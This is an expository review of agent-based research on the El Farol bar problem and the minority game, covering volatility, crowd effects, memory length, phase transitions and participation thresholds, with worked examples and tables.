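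Evolution may not be the main reason for the lower mean. Rand and Stonedahl built a similar model in *The El Farol Bar Problem and Computational Effort* and varied how many rounds of evolution the agents ran each week. With ten rounds, the mean was 56.5, close to Fogel and colleagues' result. With none, the agents had fixed predictors, as Arthur's did, and the mean was still only 57.7. About two-thirds of the shortfall from 60 therefore appeared without any evolution. Both models began with random weights between −1 and 1, so the kind of predictor may matter more than whether it evolves.

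However, as the number of rounds of evolution increased to twenty, mean attendance tended to fall, attendance fluctuated more, and fewer people had a good evening. Rand and Stonedahl suspected that agents that search harder end up with similar predictors and so act alike, but did not measure how similar the predictors became.

Arthur had suggested genetic programming, which evolves whole formulas by recombining their parts, as a test. Edmonds (1999), in *Gossip, Sexual Recombination and the El Farol bar*, used it in a model where agents could also talk to one another and base their decisions on what particular agents said or did. He scored strategies by their payoffs over the previous five weeks: 0.6 for an uncrowded evening at the bar, 0.5 for staying home and 0.4 for a crowded evening. Attendance fluctuated irregularly around capacity, as Arthur had expected. But the run that Edmonds describes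 in detail had only ten agents and lasted 100 weeks, so it is weak evidence about whether the mean was exactly at capacity. One of the ten agents also ended up always going and another never going, while Arthur's agents kept switching between the two.

### Averages that miss capacity

Arthur used a single capacity, 60 out of 100, but the choice of capacity affects how close attendance settles to it. *El Farol Revisited* (Luş, Aydın, Keten and colleagues, 2005), which shares its title with Böhm's paper, varied capacity across almost the whole range. Its agents choose from a common pool of up to 76 predictors, keep one for as long as it leads to the right choice, and replace it at random when it doesn't. Mean attendance equalled capacity only when capacity was half the population. It exceeded lower capacities and fell short of higher ones, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the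 distance from one half.

Luş and colleagues proposed that attendance converges to a "perceived" capacity that differs from the real one. This describes the result without explaining it, since every agent in the model knows the real capacity and the researchers chose the shape of the perception to match the simulated means. The limits on attendance suggest a simpler possibility. With a capacity of 60, attendance can fall 60 below capacity but rise only 40 above it. If crowded and quiet weeks are about equally common, large swings will pull the mean below 60 while the median stays there. The effect would vanish at a capacity of 50 and reverse below it, as in their results. It would also explain the long run of Arthur's code, where the mean was slightly below a median of exactly 60.

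Mean attendance also depends on the rule agents use to replace predictors. Atilgan and Atilgan, in *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol attendees*, compared three such rules with a capacity of 60. When agents remembered only a few weeks, mean attendance was near 50 under all three. It rose as memory grew, reaching 60 if agents dropped a predictor as soon as it failed and picked another at random, but levelling off below 60 if they chose the predictor with the best record.

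Agents with the best-record rules also relied heavily on predictors of the form "same as k weeks ago". These predictors made up about 90 percent of those in use when agents added up each predictor's past successes. Atilgan and Atilgan took this as a hint that attendance contained cycles, although Arthur had reported that agents who look for cycles quickly remove them.

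## When does learning make attendance swing more than chance would?

Learning made attendance swing more than chance would in the long run of Arthur's code, where the standard deviation was 12.8, compared with 4.9 for random choice. Johnson, Jarvis and colleagues examined how the swings depend on the number of predictors each agent holds in *Volatility and Agent Adaptability in a Self-Organizing Market* (1998). They simulated 100 agents and a bar with a capacity of 60. Each agent drew its predictors at random from a common pool of 45, which included averages of recent attendance and predictors that repeated the attendance from some weeks earlier. The standard deviation was lowest when agents had about four predictors each and rose when they had more.

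An agent with one predictor has to keep using it even if it is poor, so a few alternatives help. But as agents hold more of the pool, their sets overlap more and they act more alike. Attendance then clusters above and below 60 instead of near it. A larger pool makes agents less alike, and volatility fell as the pool grew, up to a limit.

Attendance seems to have varied more than it would have by chance, even when these agents had close to the best number of predictors. With five predictors each, the formula that Johnson and colleagues found to fit their results fairly well gives a standard deviation of 9.8, twice that of random choice.

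### The rules of the minority game

A predictor can be almost any formula, which makes the bar problem hard to analyse. Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), simplified it into the minority game. In every round, each of N agents, where N is odd, chooses one of two options, and those who make the less common choice win. Everyone then learns which option won, but not by how much.

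Agents remember the last m results, so there are 2^m possible histories. A strategy is a table that lists one option for each history, so there are 16 possible strategies when m = 2, 256 when m = 3 and 65,536 when m = 4. Each agent draws s strategies at random before the game and keeps them throughout. A strategy gains a point whenever it would have picked the winning option. Each agent follows its highest-scoring strategy and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

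A game with five agents is small enough to play by hand. The options are room 0 and room 1, and m = 1, so agents remember only which room won last. There are then four strategies: "always 0", "always 1", "repeat" (choose the room that won last time) and "switch" (choose the other one). Each agent holds two of them.

| Agent | Strategies |
|---|---|
| 1 | always 0, switch |
| 2 | repeat, always 1 |
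| 3 | always 0, always 1 |
| 4 | repeat, switch |
| 5 | always 1, switch |

Suppose room 0 won just before the game began. All scores start at zero, so coin tosses settle the first round.

| Round | Last winner | Agents in room 0 | Agents in room 1 | Winner | Strategies that gain a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 0 | always 0, repeat |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | always 1, switch |
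| 3 | 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 | 0 | always 0, switch |

In round 2 the agents face the same history as in round 1. Four of them hold a strategy that has just gained a point for choosing room 0, so they choose room 0 again and lose. Agent 5 wins because neither of its strategies has scored. After that round, all four strategies have one point. Coin tosses therefore settle any disagreement between an agent's strategies again, and the split in round 3 is nearly even.

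### Crowds and anticrowds

The same alternation occurs in large populations. Savit, Manuca and Riolo explained it in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* for agents with two strategies and a short memory. When a history first comes up, the agents split roughly evenly. Suppose room 1 wins. Every strategy that recommended room 1 after that history gains a point. The next time the history comes up, only agents whose strategies both recommend room 0 choose it, and they make up about a quarter of the population. The other 75 percent choose room 1 and lose. The strategies that recommended room 0 now gain a point, which levels the scores, so the agents split roughly evenly again the third time.

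If 101 agents alternated like this throughout, volatility would be more than 300. If they chose between the two rooms at random, it would be N/4, or about 25. The actual swings are smaller than constant alternation would produce, because a strategy's score adds up its points from all histories. When there are many histories, more agents have a favourite strategy that a single point cannot displace.

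De Cara, Pla and Guinea found in *Competition, efficiency and collective behavior in the "El Farol" bar model* that when agents had short memories, the distribution of the number in each room had three peaks. Half of the rounds were close to an even split, and a quarter fell in a peak on each side. Agents with the highest-scoring strategies did worse than the rest, as in round 2 of the small game. When every agent held all 16 strategies for a two-round memory, the outer peaks were at the extremes, with almost everyone in the same room.

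Johnson, Hart and Hui, in *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*, worked out how groups of agents who share a strategy affect volatility. An agent who tosses a coin contributes a variance of 1/4, so ten independent agents contribute 2.5. Ten agents who follow the same strategy form a crowd that always moves together, so they contribute 10²/4 = 25. There may also be an anticrowd of agents using the opposite strategy, which recommends the other room after every history. An anticrowd of eight cancels eight of the crowd, leaving a net group of two that contributes 2²/4 = 1. Eighteen independent agents would have contributed 4.5, so a crowd and an anticrowd of similar size make the outcome steadier than chance would.

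Anticrowds are small when memory is short, because few agents have to use a bad strategy. The calculation uses a reduced list of 2 × 2^m strategies, any two of which are either exact opposites or agree on half of the histories. When m = 2, the list has eight strategies. An agent who draws two of them has a 1 − (7/8)², or 23 percent, chance of holding the highest-scoring one. The agent uses the lowest-scoring one only after drawing it twice, a 1/64 chance. Among 101 agents, a crowd of about 24 therefore faces an anticrowd of one or two. Adding up all four pairs of opposite strategies gives a volatility of about 209, eight times the chance value.

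If each agent had six strategies, more than half of the agents would use the highest-scoring strategy and almost none would use its opposite. This fits Challet and Zhang's finding that, with 1,001 agents and m = 5, success rates tended to fall as the number of strategies per agent rose from two to nine. They thought agents with more strategies switched too readily to one that had just done well, and suggested requiring a larger lead in score before switching.

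Crowds also form in the bar problem. If each agent holds 4 of 45 predictors, about 9 of 100 agents share the most popular one, and if each holds 23, about 51 do. Johnson and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate the volatility of attendance, and their estimate matched bar simulations much better than the coin-tossing formula did. But the estimate leaves out anticrowds and rises with every additional predictor, so it explains why volatility rose beyond four predictors in the 1998 simulations, but not why volatility first fell.

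### From worse than chance to better

What matters most for volatility is the number of histories per agent, α = 2^m/N. Savit and colleagues varied both m and N and found that σ²/N depends almost entirely on this ratio. The chance value of σ²/N is 0.25. (Many later papers code the two options as −1 and +1 and measure the difference between the two groups, which makes the chance value 1.) With 101 agents and two strategies each, their simulations gave these results:

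| Memory m | Histories 2^m | α | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | far above chance |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | below chance |
| 6 | 64 | 0.63 | lowest |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | approaching chance from below |

When α is small, there are few distinct strategies, so many agents share the best ones and crowds outweigh anticrowds. The standard deviation of attendance then grows in proportion to N, rather than √N as under random choice. At intermediate values, more agents hold only low-scoring strategies, and the anticrowds they form cancel much of the crowds' effect on attendance. When α is large, there are so many strategies that two agents rarely use the same one or its opposite. They act almost independently, and the standard deviation approaches its value under random choice.

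This pattern also holds when the reward varies with the number of winners. Li, VanDeemen and Savit, in *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, tested rewards that rose or fell with the size of the minority, including a fixed prize split among the winners. Coordination was still best at α of about 0.35, even when the rewards strongly favoured small minorities. Agents would have to take turns losing to exploit such rewards, but choosing strategies by cumulative score does not lead them to do so.

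### Predictability and the best memory

Predictability, H, measures whether the last m results help to forecast the next one. Each history of m results has a mean number of agents who choose room 1 in the round that follows it. H is the squared difference between that mean and N/2, averaged over all histories. Suppose 101 agents remember one result, and the mean attendance in room 1 is 54.5 after room 0 wins and 46.5 after room 1 wins. Both means are 4 away from 50.5, so H = 16, and an outsider could profit by choosing the room that won last time.

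A game can be volatile even when H is zero. If 76 agents choose room 1 on one occurrence of a history and 25 on the next, the mean is 50.5, so the history doesn't help predict which room will win. An agent with a longer memory might still detect the alternation. Savit and colleagues studied a game where agents remembered four results. They found that each room was equally likely to win after every sequence of four, but not after every sequence of five, so the agents had removed only the information that their strategies could use.

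For agents with two strategies, physicists have calculated exactly where predictability disappears. In an infinitely large population with α held fixed, H is zero below α_c = 0.3374 and positive above it. They call this change a phase transition, and they call the phase with H = 0 symmetric because neither option has an advantage after any history.

Challet and colleagues derive this from the fact that learning minimises H. For H to reach zero, the two options must balance after each of the 2^m histories, which requires enough agents who still switch between strategies. Near the transition, about two-thirds of agents have settled permanently on one strategy. The remaining 0.3374N agents are just enough to balance 0.3374N histories. With more histories than that, some imbalance remains, and some agents can win more than half the time.

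Coordination is best at the boundary between the two phases, which gives the best memory length. Setting 2^m/N equal to 0.3374 gives

m ≈ log₂(0.3374 N).

For N = 100, the transition falls at a memory of log₂ 33.74, or about 5.1. The introduction to the 2003 preprint by Challet and colleagues gives m ≈ α_c log₂ N instead, which would be 2.2, but this formula doesn't follow from the paper's definition of α. In the simulations with 101 agents, the best memory was 6. The exact result assumes infinitely many agents, and a memory of 5 puts 101 agents just below the transition, where some crowding may remain.

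The best memory length increases with the number of strategies each agent has. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, report that α_c rises by about one half for each strategy beyond the second. With four strategies it is about 1.34, so a hundred agents would need a memory of about 7. *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?* gives a rougher rule, that agents coordinate better than chance when 2^(m+1), the number of substantially different strategies, is close to Ns, the total number the agents hold.

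Volatility below α_c also depends on how the game starts and how strictly agents follow the scores. Yeung and Zhang explain that volatility is lower if each agent begins with a strong preference for one of its strategies, or sometimes uses a strategy that does not have the best score. Both make it less likely that many agents will switch at once. Neither affects volatility above α_c.

### When the bar problem becomes a minority game

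The minority game has a capacity of half the population, while Arthur's bar holds 60 percent. Challet and colleagues studied a simplified bar problem in which agents remember only which weeks were crowded and payoffs are symmetric. They showed that attendance still fluctuates as in the minority game, with the same α_c, if the strategies are unbiased. Strategies are unbiased if, on average, they recommend going after a fraction L/N of histories, where L is the capacity and N is the number of agents. With a hundred agents and a capacity of 60, that fraction is 60 percent.

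A small bias changes the result because learning must then also correct the mean, and it can do so only within limits. For a hundred agents, the limit from the equations of Challet and colleagues is about 13 percentage points in either direction with a two-week memory, and about one point with a five-week memory. Beyond the limit, mean attendance differs from capacity and H is positive.

When memory is short, a limited bias in the strategies makes attendance steadier. In simulations by Challet and colleagues with a capacity of 60, strategies recommended going half the time, so they were unbiased for a population of 120. With a two-week memory, volatility peaked near that population, and more agents chose wrongly than if they had decided at random. Volatility was lower for somewhat larger or smaller populations, but rose again as mean attendance moved further from capacity. With a six-week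 memory, there was no peak, and volatility was lowest when the strategies were unbiased.

The equivalence does not strictly cover Arthur's own simulation, whose agents use exact attendance figures and score predictors by accuracy. Still, the large swings and rough alternation in the extended run of his code resemble the crowded phase.

### Does the history have to be real?

In all these explanations, agents respond to what happened in earlier rounds. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna tested whether this was necessary by showing the agents false histories. In each round, all 101 agents saw the same random sequence of m results, but strategies still gained points for picking the actual winner. Volatility was the same as with real histories for every value of m, and it still reached its minimum at intermediate values. When each agent saw a different random history, volatility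 equalled the chance value.

Cavagna concluded that the agents needed a common signal that let them respond to the same situation in different ways, and that they were not forecasting from an understanding of the past. The parameter m mattered because it set the number of possible signals.

Challet and Marsili replied in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* that this holds only below α_c. Above it, after some histories, one room is more likely to win than the other, so some sequences of results come up more often than others. The agents then effectively face fewer situations than the 2^m they would face with random histories. This lowers the effective value of α, so volatility and predictability are both lower with real histories than with random ones.

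Larger simulations showed that real history can also matter below α_c. In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues used up to 3,232 agents and found higher volatility with real histories than with random ones when α was below about 0.2. In that range, the real sequence of results tends to pass through every history twice in 2 × 2^m rounds, with a different room winning each time. All strategies then have nearly equal scores again, so agents readily switch together. Random histories do not reset the scores this regularly, so scores drift further apart, more agents stick to one strategy, and attendance swings less. Ho and colleagues believe that earlier studies missed the difference because they used only 101 agents. In *Effective memory of the minority game*, Hung and Liaw also report substantial differences in the symmetric phase.

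Cavagna's claim is therefore too strong, although the three regimes still appear when histories are random. *Algorithmic Complexity in Minority Game* objects to relying on volatility for this comparison at all, because volatility does not capture patterns in the order of results.

### When more effort makes the bar less useful

Longer memory can benefit individuals as well as the group. Challet and Zhang mixed 1,001 agents with memories of 1 to 10, and those with longer memories won more often, up to a memory of about 6. Longer memory also gives agents a wider range of strategies, which reduces crowding when α is small, but more computation does not help if it leads them all to the same conclusion.

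In Rand and Stonedahl's bar simulations, more rounds of evolution led to fewer good evenings. If 59 people attend, 59 have a good evening, but if 61 attend, nobody does, a difference that mean attendance doesn't show. Measured over the last 100 weeks of each 500-week run, the number of good evenings declined more clearly with added evolution than mean attendance did. Larger fluctuations in attendance probably contributed, since they produce both overcrowded weeks and weeks with many empty places.

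Rand and Stonedahl called their results tentative, and they had not measured how alike the predictors became. Agents that evolved their predictors for more rounds each week also did more evolution in total over a run, but initial checks suggested that this did not explain the results.

An experiment by Challet and Zhang gives more direct evidence that similarity among agents causes large swings. At regular intervals, they replaced the worst-performing agent in a minority game with a copy of the best. Exact copies filled the population with agents holding the same strategies, and fluctuations became very large. Fluctuations shrank when one of the copy's strategies was allowed to change at random, which kept some variety in the population.

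## What happens when agents sit out until a strategy has a good enough record?

The agents described so far act in every round, however badly their strategies have done. Suppose an agent has two strategies that would have picked the winning option in 200 and 180 of the last 500 rounds. It follows the first, although tossing a coin would have been right about 250 times. Challet, Marsili and Zhang pointed out in *Minority Games and stylized facts* that such an agent only compares its strategies with each other and ignores whether either is good. They expected that nobody would stay in the basic minority game for long if they could leave, because most players lose.

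In 1999, two groups of physicists let agents sit out. In September, *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, by Challet, Marsili and Zhang, let agents decline to play if they saw no possible gain. A few weeks later, *Trader Dynamics in a Model Market*, by Johnson, Hart and colleagues, set a minimum past success rate for taking part.

### Staying home and abstaining

A person may stay home on a Thursday because a predictor they trust forecasts a crowd, or because they have no predictor they trust. In these models, only the second person is abstaining, which means taking neither option in a round while continuing to score one's strategies. In *Anatomy of extreme events in a complex adaptive system*, Jefferies, Lamper and Johnson make this distinction explicit by having each agent first decide whether to enter a game in which "go home" is one of the two options. In a market, selling is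 likewise one of the options, so only a trader who does not trade is abstaining.

With symmetric payoffs, the two kinds of absence have different consequences:

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Go | +1 | −1 |
| Stay home, expecting a crowd | −1 | +1 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

If staying home has a fixed payoff of 0, an agent who sits out for lack of a good predictor gets the same payoff as one who stays home to avoid a forecast crowd, and both leave a place free at the bar. Requiring a good record changes what an agent does only when a poor predictor forecasts room at the bar. The agent would have gone, but now stays home. If the predictor forecasts a crowd, the agent stays home either way. For any given set of scores, the requirement can therefore lower attendance but never raise it.

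Lamper, Jefferies and colleagues (2002) added abstaining to a version of the bar problem in *Managing catastrophic changes in a collective*. Their model becomes Arthur's if capacity is constant and everyone has to act, but in their examples capacity is a fixed fraction of the number of active agents. If that fraction were 0.6, the bar would have room for 60 people when all 100 act, but only 36 when 40 of them abstain. This makes sense for a market, where success depends on the balance between buyers and sellers, but the size of a real bar doesn't depend on how many people are considering a visit.

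### The participation threshold

Johnson and colleagues had in mind traders who watch a market without trading until they feel confident enough to join. In each round, an agent looks at its best strategy's success rate, r, which is the fraction of the last T rounds in which the strategy would have picked the winning option. The agent follows the strategy if r clears a participation threshold, r_min, and otherwise abstains. It keeps scoring its strategies while it sits out, so it can return when one improves.

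Yeung and Zhang describe an equivalent way to set up the rule. Each agent receives an extra, inactive strategy that always recommends sitting out and whose score equals the threshold. The agent then follows its highest-scoring strategy as usual, but one of the candidates is now to do nothing. (In some versions the score of the inactive strategy grows steadily over time, like interest on savings.)

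Physicists call the result the grand canonical minority game, or more plainly the minority game with abstention. The first name comes from the grand canonical ensemble, which describes a physical system whose number of particles can vary. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* (Chan and Galla, 2026) adds the option to abstain to a different game. Each player plays a separate two-person game with random payoffs against every other player, but must choose the same action in all of them. In the extended version, some players may abstain and others must always take part. Chan and Galla conclude that players often cannot learn a stable way to play such games, even with only two actions. Whether learning settles down depends mainly on how quickly players forget past payoffs and how competitive the game is.

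Most later papers on the minority game with abstention use a net score, which is a strategy's wins minus its losses over the last T rounds. A success rate of r corresponds to a net score of

T(2r − 1).

A success rate of 0.51 over 500 rounds means 255 wins and 245 losses, for a net score of 10. In *Predictability of large future changes in a competitive evolving population*, Lamper, Howison and Johnson used a rate of 0.53 over 100 rounds, and Lamper, Jefferies and colleagues used the same rate over 60 rounds. Hart, Lamper and Johnson used 0.52 over 60 rounds in *Crash Avoidance in a Complex System*. The last column of the table gives the chance that a strategy would reach the threshold if it had a 50% chance of winning each round.

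| Model | Rounds T | Success rate | Wins needed | Net score needed | Chance of qualifying by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 500 | 0.51 | 255 | 10 | 34% |
| Lamper and colleagues | 100 | 0.53 | 53 | 6 | 31% |
| Lamper and colleagues | 60 | 0.53 | 32 | 4 | 35% |
| Hart and colleagues | 60 | 0.52 | 32 | 4 | 35% |

The last two thresholds are the same in practice, because 52 percent of 60 rounds is 31.2 and 53 percent is 31.8, so both require 32 wins. None of the four is demanding. More than half the time, an agent with two worthless strategies would have at least one that qualifies, although Lamper, Howison and Johnson say that their agents take part only if they believe they have a better than average chance of winning.

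A given success rate is a stricter test when T is larger. A worthless strategy often reaches 0.53 over 100 rounds, but would almost never do so over 10,000. How agents forget also matters. Jefferies and Johnson, in *Designing agent-based market models*, describe a version in which old results fade gradually instead of dropping out after T rounds. Each round, the agent multiplies every score by 1 − 1/T before adding the latest result. With T = 50, a worthless strategy then has about a 2 percent chance of scoring 10 or more, compared with 10 percent when the last 50 rounds count equally. Scores are also no longer whole numbers, so they rarely tie. Lamper, Jefferies and colleagues note that this removes one source of randomness, the coin tosses that settle ties between strategies. The model then needs occasional rounds in which nobody acts, so that other coin tosses can keep it from repeating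 a fixed cycle.

### Steady activity and sudden spikes

Johnson and colleagues simulated 1,001 agents with two strategies each and a threshold of 0.51 over 500 rounds. They recorded the number of active agents, which they called the volume, and a simple price that rose or fell in proportion to the difference between buyers and sellers. When agents remembered the last six results, there were always some active agents, and the price made no large jumps in a single round. With a memory of two results, there were often no active agents. Activity then returned in large spikes, which came with large jumps in the price. Windows longer than 500 rounds gave similar results.

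The difference comes largely from how many agents share each strategy. Together, the agents hold 2,002 strategies, while the reduced list described earlier has only 8 strategies for a memory of two and 128 for a memory of six.

| Memory m | Distinct strategies | Holdings of each | Agents who hold a given strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | about 250 | about 235 |
| 6 | 128 | about 16 | about 16 |

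The last two columns differ because some agents draw the same strategy twice. When a single strategy clears the threshold, about 235 agents become active at once with the shorter memory and about 16 with the longer memory, and they all choose the same option. The group of 16 makes little difference if other strategies are already in use, some of which will recommend the opposite option.

Sharing explains the size of the spikes but does not fully explain the quiet periods. If only one strategy has cleared the threshold, everyone who acts is on the same side, so they are the majority and lose. The strategy loses a point each time and soon falls below the threshold, and its holders drop out together. When nobody acts, the two options tie at zero, and in the versions by Lamper and by Hart and their colleagues, a coin toss decides the winner. The scores then drift at random until another strategy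 qualifies. With 128 strategies, it is much less likely that none qualifies.

Both populations would be in the crowded phase if everyone had to act, because the number of histories per agent is 0.004 for the shorter memory and 0.06 for the longer one, both well below the critical value of 0.3374. Agents with a memory of six therefore still crowd, but in smaller groups that are less likely to enter and leave together.

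Jefferies, Lamper and Johnson observe that an agent is unlikely to have more than one qualifying strategy when the net threshold is zero or more. Its behavior therefore depends mainly on whether a strategy has cleared the threshold, and less on how its strategies rank.

### How many agents act at each threshold?

In *From market games to real-world markets*, presented in 2000, Jefferies, Hart and colleagues simulated 101 agents, each with two strategies, a memory of two results and scores kept over 50 rounds. They varied the threshold across its full range. Agents acted most of the time at low thresholds and hardly at all at high ones, with a transition in between.

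They approximated this transition by treating every strategy's score as the result of 50 independent coin tosses. An agent abstains only if all s of its strategies fall short, so the expected number of active agents is

N × (1 − P[score < r_min]^s),

where r_min is now a net score. For a threshold of 10, a strategy needs 30 wins in 50 rounds. The chance of fewer is 0.899, and the chance that both of an agent's strategies fall short is 0.899², or 0.808. The remaining 19.2 percent of 101 agents is about 19. Other thresholds give these results:

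| Net threshold | Wins needed | Chance that one strategy falls short | Active agents expected | If strategies must exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 20 | 0.06 | 101 | 100 |
| 0 | 25 | 0.44 | 81 | 70 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.90 | 19 | 12 |
| 20 | 35 | 0.997 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The last column is there because the paper's text and formula are inconsistent. In the text, an agent plays only if its best score is greater than r_min, but the formula also includes agents whose best score equals r_min. With only 50 rounds, this changes the expected number of agents who play by 11 when r_min is zero.

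Jefferies and colleagues call the formula a coarse approximation. It reproduces the fall in activity from nearly all agents to nearly none, but it doesn't include the memory length, m. For the simulations by Johnson and colleagues, it gives an average of about 570 active agents whether the agents remember two results or six, so it cannot explain why activity was continuous in one case and often absent in the other.

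One reason is that the whole population shares a single set of strategy scores. As Jefferies, Hart and Johnson explain in *Deterministic Dynamics in the Minority Game*, every agent rewards and penalises a given strategy in the same way. Opposite strategies have opposite scores, since one wins whenever the other loses. With a memory of two, the eight strategies form four such pairs, and at most one strategy in each pair can have a positive score.

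This has a large effect on the fluctuations, even if the scores are otherwise random. Suppose there are again 101 agents and a net threshold of 10. Each strategy has a 10 percent chance of qualifying, so each pair has a 20 percent chance of containing one that qualifies. If the four pairs are independent, there is a chance of 0.8⁴, or about 40 percent, that no strategy qualifies and nobody acts. If one strategy qualifies, about 24 agents act, and if two do, about 44 act. The average is still about 18, close to the formula's 19, but the standard deviation is about 17, compared with 4 from the formula for independent agents.

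Real scores also differ from sums of coin tosses because, in the crowded phase, they are pulled back towards zero. A strategy that does well attracts a crowd, which then loses. Jefferies, Hart and Johnson derived the average strength of this pull in a game where everyone has to act and scores change in proportion to the size of the majority. They compared it with the steady drift that arises because some strategies happen to have more holders than others. By their formulas, for 101 agents, the pull is about four and a half times as strong as the drift with a memory of two, but slightly weaker than the drift with a memory of seven.

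Granath and Perez-Diaz (2015), in *Diffusion and localization of relative strategy scores in the Minority Game*, simulated 101 agents with the longer memory of seven. Some agents had one strategy that did consistently better than the other, so the gap between the two scores kept widening. Other agents switched between their strategies, and the gap stayed near zero, partly because an agent adds to the number on its own side and so makes the strategy it is using slightly more likely to lose. None of the agents could abstain. If they could, an agent with a strategy whose score rose steadily would play almost all the time, while an agent whose strategies both fell steadily in score would drop out for good.

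The coin-toss approximation doesn't always improve when T is much larger than the number of histories, although Jefferies, Hart and colleagues expected it to because many of these effects would average out. If the crowded phase alternated perfectly between winning options, each history would contribute at most one point to a strategy's net score, however long the window was. With four histories, no score could then exceed 4. Coin-toss scores have a standard deviation of about 7 over 50 rounds and 22 over 500, so a longer window would make the approximation worse. The approximation should work better at high thresholds, where long periods pass without anyone acting and coin tosses decide which option wins.

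### The peak at one half

Johnson and colleagues found that the number of active agents fluctuated much more when r_min was 0.5 than at any other value. They compared the peak's shape to a lambda transition, a change of state in which a physical quantity rises steeply near a critical temperature. They expected traders to use thresholds of 0.5 or more, because commissions and other costs make the average trade lose money. The peak therefore seemed to support the conjecture that real markets operate near a critical point.

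The pairing of opposite strategies explains more simply why a threshold of 0.5 is special. Below 0.5, at least one strategy in every pair qualifies, because when one has won less than half the time, the other has won more. So at least half of all strategies are available. If agents draw them evenly, at most a quarter of agents hold two that don't qualify, which leaves at least 75 percent always active. Above 0.5, at most one strategy in each pair can qualify, so at most 75 percent of agents are active, and the number can fall to zero. Challet and colleagues similarly report that if there are enough agents and they act on any strategy with a positive score, about 75 percent take part.

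Some peak near r_min = 0.5 would appear even if each agent's scores came from its own independent coin tosses. With two strategies each and a window of 500 rounds, the expected share of active agents would fall from 90 percent to 10 percent as r_min rises from about 0.49 to 0.54. The number of active agents can vary much only within this range, because nearly all agents act below it and hardly any act above it. Shared scores would make the peak higher, and the pull towards zero in the crowded phase would make it narrower, since most scores would be very close to the threshold.

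None of this rules out a critical point, but a peak at one population size is weak evidence for one, because physicists usually identify a critical point by how such a peak changes as the system grows. Johnson and colleagues do not report how the peak changes with population size, and they cite unpublished work for the comparison with a lambda transition.

### Thresholds based on an agent's own success

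An agent's own record includes only what it did, so it can differ from its strategies' scores. Jefferies, Hart and colleagues therefore considered a second kind of threshold, on the agent's own net score over the last T rounds. A win adds 1, a loss subtracts 1 and abstaining adds 0. They found a similar transition from high to low activity.

This version makes it harder for an agent to return. Under the original rule, an abstaining agent keeps scoring its strategies and can come back when one of them improves. Under the second rule, an abstaining agent's own score changes only as old results leave the window. The score may rise for a while if losses leave before wins, but after T rounds of abstaining it is zero. If the threshold is positive, the agent can then never act again, and a population that starts with no record would never begin. If the threshold is negative, every agent that stops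 acting eventually returns, even if its strategies are still poor.

Jefferies, Hart and colleagues then combined the two records. Each agent compares its strategies' scores with a threshold that depends on its own success:

r_min,i = max[0, −(r_i − λσ[r_i])].

Here r_i is the personal net score of agent i, σ[r_i] is the standard deviation of its success, and λ measures how averse the agent is to risk. They derived the rule by assuming that agents are rational and risk-averse. They reasoned that such agents should have a threshold above zero, never use a strategy that has lost more often than it has won, and take fewer risks when they are losing.

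In their simulations, λ was 0.07 and T was 50. An agent that acted in every round and won at random half the time would have a standard deviation of about 7, so λσ would be about 0.5. The table uses this value to show how often an agent would act if it held two strategies with coin-toss scores.

| Agent's own net score | Threshold | Wins a strategy needs out of 50 | Chance that the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
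| +10 | 0 | 26 | 69% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 26 | 69% |
| −4 | 4.5 | 28 | 42% |
| −10 | 10.5 | 31 | 12% |

The rule makes losing agents more cautious. An agent that is 10 points down acts about one-sixth as often as one that has broken even. The true difference may be larger, because an agent with a poor record is likely to hold poor strategies. The rule also excludes every strategy with more losses than wins, since the threshold is never negative.

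The threshold fits the assumption of risk aversion less well. An agent with a clearly positive record has a threshold of exactly zero, so it will act on a strategy that has won only 26 times out of 50. The risk-aversion term, λσ, also makes no difference to who acts. Scores are whole numbers, so a strategy needs a score of 11 whether the threshold is 10 or 10.5. The term could matter only if it reached a full point, which would require a standard deviation of more than 14. It does slightly affect how much agents trade in the full market model, where they invest in proportion to the gap between their best strategy's score and the threshold.

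An agent's caution is also temporary. While it abstains, zeros replace the losses in its window, so its threshold falls back to about zero within 50 rounds, whether or not it has found a better strategy. This avoids the permanent exits that a fixed positive threshold on personal success would cause. In a simulation of 151 agents with a memory of three, thresholds varied widely after 6,000 rounds. All the agents used the same formula and the same λ, so this variation came from differences in their recent results, not in how much risk they were willing to take.

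## Does a good past record justify joining in?

An agent earns nothing from a strategy's past successes if it was sitting out when they happened. In 2001 Challet and colleagues showed how an agent can therefore lose points by following a simple participation rule. Suppose an agent has one strategy and acts only while the strategy's score, counted from the start of the game, is above zero. Each round, the score rises or falls by the difference between the numbers of people choosing the two options. The score climbs from −3 to +1 while the agent watches. The agent then joins, picks the option that is more popular by two people, and loses two points. The strategy's score drops to −1, so the agent leaves. The agent has lost two points over a period in which its strategy's score rose by two.

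An agent joins when its score is positive and leaves when it is zero or less, so every completed visit ends in a loss. An agent with several strategies can lose more than its best score falls, because when it switches strategies, the best score may include gains that the new strategy made while the agent was using another one. Only agents whose scores never return to zero avoid a loss.

A certain loss on completed visits doesn't prove that joining loses on average. Someone who bets on a fair coin and stops as soon as they are behind will end every completed run behind, but the bets are still fair because a few long runs that are still going make up for the losses. The argument also depends on agents counting scores from the start of the game. If they count only the last T rounds, as they do under most participation thresholds, a score can fall because an old win has left the window, and the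 agent may leave without having lost anything.

### Why speculators need producers

In the basic minority game, joining loses on average because the losers always outnumber the winners. If 60 agents choose one option and 40 choose the other, the margin is 20, so the 60 lose 20 points each and the 40 gain 20 points each, for a total of −400. The total is always minus the square of the margin, so it is never positive. Yet with a participation threshold of zero, about 75 percent of a large population keeps playing.

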